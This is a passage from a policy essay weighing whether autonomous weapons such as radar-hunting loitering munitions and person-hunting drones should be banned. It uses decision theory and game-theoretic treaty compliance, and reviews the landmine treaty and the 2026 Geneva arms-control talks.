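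An army hunting radars can usually choose when to attack, unlike a crew under rocket fire. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets can't use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions. The strongest argument for the autonomous mode is that an enemy may jam the link to the operator. Even so, armed forces have sometimes preferred to keep control. The United States, Britain and Germany all cancelled weapons of this type, partly because of controversy over autonomy, and the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to field one it couldn't control at all times.

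Most of the military advantage disappears once both sides can destroy each other's radars, but the danger of escalation may remain, because a country that has lost its radars can't see whether a larger attack is coming.

In May 2025 India reportedly used Harops against air defences in Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan claimed that India had launched dozens of Harops, according to TWZ's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* (2025). The crisis ended after four days without nuclear war, which is mildly reassuring. But the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* calls the number of air defences knocked out almost negligible compared with the number of drones sent. Because the drones mostly failed, the crisis doesn't show how Pakistan would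 have reacted if they had worked. It's also unclear whether the Harops chose their own targets. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, say this is unclear for Harpy's use in general too.

Suppose radar-hunting drones save 50 pilots' lives in a war against a nuclear-armed enemy. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, the drones cancel that benefit by raising the chance of one by one in two million. Nobody can show that the added risk is lower than that. But an air force could attack the same radars with missiles from crewed aircraft, and the Australian institute expects India and Pakistan to rely more on long-range missiles of that kind. Compared with those missiles, the drones may add little danger.

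Expected value therefore favours permitting use against an enemy without nuclear weapons in areas with few civilians. Between nuclear powers, it gives no clear answer, but maximin and minimax regret favour prohibition if escalation is the only large effect considered.

### Cheap drones that hunt people

Aguirre classed small drones that hunt people as weapons of mass destruction because one person could kill many people with them without an army. Each would combine a miniature drone, a bullet and smartphone parts. The estimate of $40 million for 100,000 deaths, or $400 per death, is based on 200,000 drones at $100 each, with half of them failing and the price doubled to cover delivery.

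Aguirre also thought the drones might fit in one 40-foot shipping container. Such a container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each drone would have to fold into a cube seven centimetres across, and even then there would be no room for launch equipment.

The war in Ukraine has weakened Bogosian's objection that such cheap drones have too little range. Drones costing about $500 now hit targets kilometres away, and larger ones fly much further. Vayu Aerospace, an Indian aviation magazine, describes how Iran sent waves of Shahed-136 drones against four Gulf states at once in 2026, but aimed them at installations rather than individual people.

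Bogosian's half-hour of warning is based on a single launch point and a speed of 20 kilometres an hour. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drones would reach people ten kilometres away in six minutes. An attacker could also release them from several places or from aircraft. SIPRI describes an American test in 2016 in which three fighter jets released 103 small surveillance drones that flew as a swarm, though Aguirre's attack would need almost 2,000 times as many.

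Even with little warning, most people would be indoors or in vehicles, and small drones would soon run out of power. Bogosian suggested that cities could cover pavements and install anti-drone guns in crowded places. Aguirre replied that having to protect every exposed place would itself be a heavy burden. Russian pilots have hit homes and buses in Ukraine, so walls don't always protect people, but a drone that can break through them costs more than $100.

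The table shows what these objections do to the estimate. The $600 price is that of a Ukrainian-style drone with terminal guidance, and the 5% success rate is invented:

| Assumptions | Drones needed for 100,000 deaths | Cost, including delivery |
|---|---:|---:|
| $100 each, half kill someone (Aguirre) | 200,000 | $40 million |
| $600 each, half kill someone | 200,000 | $240 million |
| $600 each, 5% kill someone | 2 million | $2.4 billion |

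Aguirre's $40 million therefore looks too low for now, but $2.4 billion is still less than 5% of the Pentagon's $53.6 billion drone request. Bogosian's argument that no terrorist group could make hundreds of thousands of these drones remains plausible, but a state could make that many. At its 2025 rate of production, Ukraine could build 200,000 small drones in less than a month and two million in about eight months.

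The software that would choose the victims is the least developed part. When Bogosian doubted that anyone was building such drones, Aguirre pointed to *Slippery Slope* (2019), in which the Dutch peace organisation PAX says that the Turkish manufacturer STM was adding facial recognition to its Kargu drone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count at least 14 other models whose specifications suggest they can target individual people. But CEPA reports that UN investigators had no evidence for their claim that a Kargu attacked autonomously in Libya, and STM says a human operator must order each attack.

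Using these drones lawfully is harder than using them for mass murder, because an army that obeys the law needs a machine that can tell civilians from soldiers. SIPRI found that sentry guns could detect people by heat and movement but couldn't make that distinction. Someone who wants to kill everyone in a street doesn't need it, so the danger may arrive before the humanitarian benefit.

That benefit may be small anyway. A pilot who picks each target from a distance is already out of danger, and more soldiers may die if both armies let drones hunt them. If these drones still accounted for a tenth of Bogosian's thirty-year saving, or 65,250 lives, permitting them would have to raise the chance of an attack killing 100,000 people by 65 percentage points to cancel the benefit. If they accounted for only a hundredth, an increase of 6.5 points would be enough, and if they saved nobody, any increase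 would mean that permitting them did more harm than good.

Expected value probably favours prohibition because the lower estimates of the saving are more plausible, but a supporter of the drones who could show the larger saving would have a strong case. Minimax regret also favours prohibition if the saving is a hundredth, but it favours permission if the saving is a tenth. Maximin favours prohibition only if prohibition would prevent the attack, and it might not, because a government could build the drones secretly.

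The effect of these drones on escalation is hard to judge. Aguirre expected their attacks to be difficult to trace and therefore more tempting. Bogosian asked whether uncertainty about who attacked would make immediate retaliation less likely. It might, but a frightened government could also retaliate against the wrong country.

### What would change each verdict

| | Rocket defences | Radar and vehicle hunters | Drones that hunt people |
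|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit once both sides have them | Fewer deaths in towns | Mostly cancels | Small or negative |
| Main cost of the race | Larger barrages, more interceptors | More attacks on air defences | Mass production that could supply a massacre |
| Escalation | Low, except with nuclear missiles | Serious between nuclear powers | Uncertain |
| Human control | Set in advance; veto lasts seconds | Depends on area and flight time | Nobody chooses the victim |
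| Expected value | Permit | Permit with few civilians near and no nuclear rival | Probably prohibit |
| Maximin | Permit if aircraft are off limits | Prohibit between nuclear powers | Prohibit if a ban would work |
| Minimax regret | Permit if aircraft are off limits | Prohibit between nuclear powers | Prohibit unless the benefit is large |

For rocket defences, the most useful evidence would be a full record of mistaken shots. The verdict would reverse if the defences shot down more than one airliner for every 4,100 interceptions, or if there were signs that leaders start wars because the defences make them feel safe.

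Armies could test radar- and vehicle-hunting weapons in realistic traffic and publish how often the weapons target civilian vehicles. A low rate would support using them nearer to towns. If the loss of radars in a crisis led a government to put its nuclear forces on alert, that would be a strong reason to forbid nuclear powers from using these weapons against each other.

Supporters of drones that hunt people would need trials showing that these drones reliably tell fighters from civilians and save more lives than drones whose pilots pick each target. Cheap defences that stopped nearly every drone would weaken the case for prohibition, but they would also make the drones less useful to armies.

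## Turning the verdict into a rule

Even if drones that hunt people do more harm than good, banning them might not be beneficial overall. A ban would prevent the harm if every state obeyed it, but if only cautious states did, the others would still have the weapon. Its value therefore depends on how likely rivals are to comply, and on what happens to the states that comply if their rivals don't.

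### How much compliance a treaty needs

In the two-state game, a country that keeps a treaty gets 0 if its rival keeps it too, but −4 if the rival secretly builds. An open race gives each side −2. If *c* is the probability that the rival complies, joining the treaty has an expected value of −4(1 − *c*). Joining beats racing when:

−4(1 − *c*) > −2, so *c* > ½

A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to comply should join, because joining is worth −1.6 and staying out is worth −2. If it thinks the chance is 40%, joining is worth −2.4, so it should stay out.

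The threshold of one-half comes from comparing two losses. If an open race costs a country *R*, and keeping a treaty that its rival breaks costs it *L*, the compliance it needs is 1 − *R*/*L*. Changing either loss moves the threshold:

| Situation | Open race | Keeping a treaty the rival breaks | Compliance needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original game | −2 | −4 | 50% |
| More dangerous race | −3 | −4 | 25% |
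| Less dangerous race | −1 | −4 | 75% |
| Inspectors catch half of all cheating in time | −2 | −3 on average | 33% |
| Defences that stop only a small secret force | −2 | −3 | 33% |
| Defences that help just as much in an open race | −1 | −3 | 67% |

People who think the race is very dangerous should therefore accept a treaty that a rival might well break. Inspection lowers the threshold because a country that discovers cheating early can start building too and end up at −2 instead of −4. Defences can move the threshold either way. If they stop a small secret force but not a mass-produced one, they make the treaty safer to join. If they work equally well against both, they also make racing less frightening, so the country needs more confidence in its rival before signing.

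Penalties don't change how much compliance A needs, but they give B a reason to comply. B gains two points by cheating whether or not A complies, so the expected penalty has to be more than two. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, a penalty slightly above four is enough. If they catch a tenth, the penalty has to be above 20, which is five times the worst loss in the game. Other states would struggle to impose a penalty that severe on a major power. A has the same incentive to cheat, so the penalties have to apply to A as well.

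Full compliance also becomes less likely as more states join. If each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 59%. With ten rivals, it is 35%. A violation matters less if the cheat is a small country whose weapons threaten few others.

A treaty can be good for the world and still bad for a country that complies with it. If A complies and B cheats, their payoffs add up to −2, compared with −4 in an open race. Amoroso and Tamburrini judge a rule by its consequences for everyone. On these numbers, they could therefore favour the treaty even if B were certain to cheat, although A would have no selfish reason to sign it.

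### Why software is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give an example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and trained experts could check the result against an objective standard.

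No such measurement shows whether a weapon chooses its own targets. Britain's Brimstone missile can work with or without a human picking the target, and looks the same either way. Inspectors could ask to read the software, but an army could install a different version after they left. It would also have a good reason to refuse, because a rival that understood the targeting software might learn to fool it. Even full access might not be enough because, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, methods for working out what happens inside a neural network can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

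Factories, stockpiles and large exercises are easier to see than software changes. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of discovering a secret drone factory in time for the other side to respond, but a 5% chance of discovering a software update that lets existing drones pick their own targets. In the game, a country would need 9% confidence that its rival wouldn't build the factory, but 49% confidence that it wouldn't install the update.

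A treaty could therefore limit things that inspectors can measure, such as the number of small armed drones or their range. But those limits would also apply to drones that people steer, including the ones Ukraine relies on for its defence. Rules that are easier to check are likely to restrict more weapons that are harmless or useful.

### Comparing the available rules

States could adopt one of several rules, or combine them. The three kinds of weapon assessed earlier would fare differently under each:

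| Rule | Rocket defences | Radar and vehicle hunters | Drones that hunt people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prohibition | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Red Cross proposal | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits | Forbidden |
| Required human control | Allowed if supervision in advance counts | Depends on the area and flight time | Probably forbidden, if the rule is strict |
| Disclosure and crisis channels | Allowed | Allowed, with warnings and agreed distances | Allowed |
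| Unilateral restraint | Each state decides | Each state decides | Each state decides |

Full prohibition would give up the most military benefit. *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) explains why the Future of Life Institute wanted a legally binding ban, ideally with enforcement. But its definition excludes missile defences because their targets aren't human. A ban on everything in the Pentagon's broader definition would include Iron Dome, which has a higher expected value than the alternative.

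Jones argued that a treaty can do good without enforcement, as the Biological Weapons Convention has. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining, and the United States could keep to the treaty anyway because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up autonomous weapons might lose much more if its neighbour cheated.

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For all others, states would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. A limit on duration would affect Harpy, which can search for hours, much more than Brimstone.

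This proposal comes close to the verdicts on the three kinds of weapon, but its definitions need to be more precise. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the first forbidden category as weapons whose operators can't predict the outcome of using force. An operator may know that a missile mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a tank, but not which one it will hit. The treaty would have to specify how much uncertainty is too much, and whether a missile that attacks tanks "targets people", since tanks have crews. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", which could cover that missile.

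The larger gap is that the Red Cross designed its proposal mainly to protect people under the laws of war, not to prevent an arms race. An underwater vehicle that trails nuclear submarines could comply with the ban on targeting people and still make nuclear war more likely. The proposal's limits on targets and situations could close this gap if states used them to protect nuclear forces and the radars that warn of an attack. Someone who favours a ban because of nuclear risk should care more about those limits than about the ban on targeting people.

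The Red Cross supports its proposal by observing that civilians have suffered widespread devastation in today's most technologically advanced wars. Human operators still chose most of the targets in those wars, so the devastation is better evidence against promises of clean warfare than against autonomy. The Red Cross also cites blinding lasers, which states banned before armies used them widely. That example supports acting early, but blinding lasers offered armies fewer advantages than drones that can fly through jamming.

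A rule requiring human control sounds simpler because almost everyone accepts the phrase. In March 2026, ThePrint reported that the draft text in Geneva called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". A Patriot crew that approved whatever the computer suggested might meet that standard. A useful rule would specify what operators need to know, how much time they need and whether they can abort an attack. The loss of the Tornado showed that a minimum time would not be enough on its own, and a strict minimum could forbid rocket defences.

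States give up much less by agreeing to disclosure and crisis channels, because they keep their weapons. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control of AI, and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits. Rivals could announce exercises, tell each other about malfunctions and agree on how far apart to keep their swarms. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea.

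In the earlier example, rival swarms met 1,000 times a year and the yearly risk of an accidental war was about 1%. Keeping them far enough apart to meet only 500 times would halve that risk. A hotline would help less, because machines could finish a battle before anyone picked up the phone. These measures would not stop the race or the spread of the weapons, but a country would lose little by agreeing to them, even if its rival cheated.

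Unilateral restraint is riskiest for a state whose rivals are already building, but the risk is smaller if the restraint is temporary. Suppose the payoffs are yearly amounts, and A halts its programme for one year out of ten. If B halts too and both hold back for the rest of the decade, A avoids a loss of 2 a year, or 20 in total. If B carries on, A loses an extra 2 that year and then resumes building. The halt is worthwhile if B has more than about a 9% chance of copying it. If catching up takes another two years, the possible loss is 6 and the threshold rises to 23%. That is still well below the one-half needed for the treaty, which was calculated on the assumption that A would remain at a disadvantage throughout.

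### How the mine treaty weighed the same question

States have already decided whether a weapon's military benefits justified its humanitarian harm. In 1996 the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study of how armies had used these mines in 26 conflicts since 1940. It concluded that the harm to civilians far outweighed the mines' limited military value. Minefields did little unless soldiers watched them and could fire on anyone trying to cross. Even professional armies found it difficult to map them properly in battle. A group of military officers endorsed the study's conclusions, which made it harder for governments to dismiss the study as naive.

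The study came closer to a complete appraisal than most arguments about autonomous weapons, because the Red Cross had real wars to examine and questioned the benefits as well as listing the harms. It was also easier to carry out, because mines don't react to each other or shorten the time for a nuclear decision. The Red Cross could therefore reach a verdict without estimating the risk of a catastrophe that had never happened.

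In 1997, countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. They negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the need for consensus had prevented a ban. The United States, Russia and China didn't join, but the treaty seems to have influenced some countries that stayed out. The United States largely stopped using these mines after 1991, though in 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine.

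In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty. ThePrint linked the withdrawals to Russian threats. Russia had never joined, so the treaty never offered these countries Russian restraint in return for their own. In the game, they had accepted the −4 outcome with respect to Russia, presumably because they thought they were unlikely to need the mines.

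A change in the facts is enough to explain their decision, even if they value civilians as much as before. Suppose a country's mines would save 2,000 lives in an invasion but kill 20 people through accidents and mines left in the ground. The mines save lives on balance if the chance of an invasion is above 1%. A government that put the chance at 0.2% when it joined the treaty and at 3% in 2025 would be right both to join and to leave.

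The military value of mines may have changed too. Russian minefields helped to halt Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, and drones made them easier to watch. The 1996 study had treated the difficulty of watching minefields as a major weakness. But anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't ban, accounted for much of the minefields' effect on Ukrainian armour, so the campaign is only partial evidence that the study underestimated anti-personnel mines.

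The weights may also have changed. Governments that feel threatened may give more weight to their own citizens' deaths, or consider the loss of independence worse than any number of accidents. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its values may be different, but so are its circumstances, because its border is short and lies in the far north. The withdrawals alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Governments would also have to publish their estimates of the chance of invasion, the lives mines would save and the number of civilian deaths.

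The withdrawals also show why the terms for leaving a treaty matter. A country can leave the mine treaty six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. This rule protects civilians when the temptation to use mines is greatest, but it also gives a country that fears invasion a reason to leave early. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no procedure for that.

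A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same problem. If Russia stayed out, its neighbours might refuse to join, or might leave at the first serious threat. Allowing them to use banned weapons against an invader would keep more of them in the treaty, but they would have to build those weapons in peacetime, so the treaty would do less to slow the arms race.

### The 2026 conference in Geneva

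Supporters of a treaty had a chance to begin formal negotiations in November 2026, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members had already done much of the drafting. On 4 September, a group of government experts adopted by consensus possible treaty elements covering human judgement and control, risk reduction, and accountability. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states considered the group's work a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

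Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Edwards reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of one. The convention has only 128 members, so that count must include non-members and doesn't measure support within the conference.

Any member could block a decision, and Russia used this power throughout the week. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued their talks informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and voluntary parts, while Germany supported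 an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

Delegates announced a compromise at 4:30 on the morning of 21 November. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted. Stanciuc reports that countries seeking firmer rules softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

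The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states would merely discuss the weapons "for the 14th year" (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Both reactions are understandable, since the group now has to draft an instrument rather than only list what one might contain, but Russia and the United States can still block a binding result in 2028.

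Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is enough. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia gave fuller reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, and that there was no convincing case for further preventive restrictions. The delegate also expected the weapons to reduce harm in war. Russia accepted that human control was important, but wanted each state to decide its form.

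Austria replied at the same meeting that new rules would provide legal clarity and prevent a "myriad of national approaches". It argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. JURIST reported that most governments at the November conference also said the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Critics suspect a less principled motive for opposing new rules, and ABC News reported that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop the weapons.

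Russia and the United States might be right about the battlefield and still not answer the wider objection. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, but they don't stop two countries from racing to build lawful weapons or placing swarms dangerously close together. Critics demand legal clarity, but even a perfectly clear rule on targeting would not reduce that danger.

Supporters could now negotiate without the countries that object, as happened with the mine treaty. They could finish sooner and write stronger rules, but would have no commitment from the states they most need to restrain. Staying with the consensus process keeps those states involved but also lets them weaken the text. Austria said that last-minute changes by a few delegations had already removed important paragraphs from the expert group's report. A country whose main rival would stay outside a stronger treaty might still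 benefit more from a weak agreement that the rival followed.

### What the United States and China said

China's position leaves more room for agreement than Russia's. At the September meeting, its delegate supported developing rules within the convention and called for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). China said in more general terms that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Trump said that some "joint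 guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

Both governments could make those statements and still oppose a binding treaty, since each could promise human control and decide for itself what that meant. An officer who launches a Harpy is involved in the decision to attack, even though the drone picks its target radar hours later. An agreement requiring a person to approve every target would forbid using the Harpy this way, while one requiring only that a person launch the weapon would not.

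The statements could still matter if they make each government more confident that the other will hold back. In the game, raising that confidence from 45% to 55% is enough to make a treaty worth joining. A spoken promise with no agreed meaning is unlikely to do that alone. The two governments could make the promise more credible by writing down which decisions need a person's approval and telling each other how their armies train people to make those decisions.
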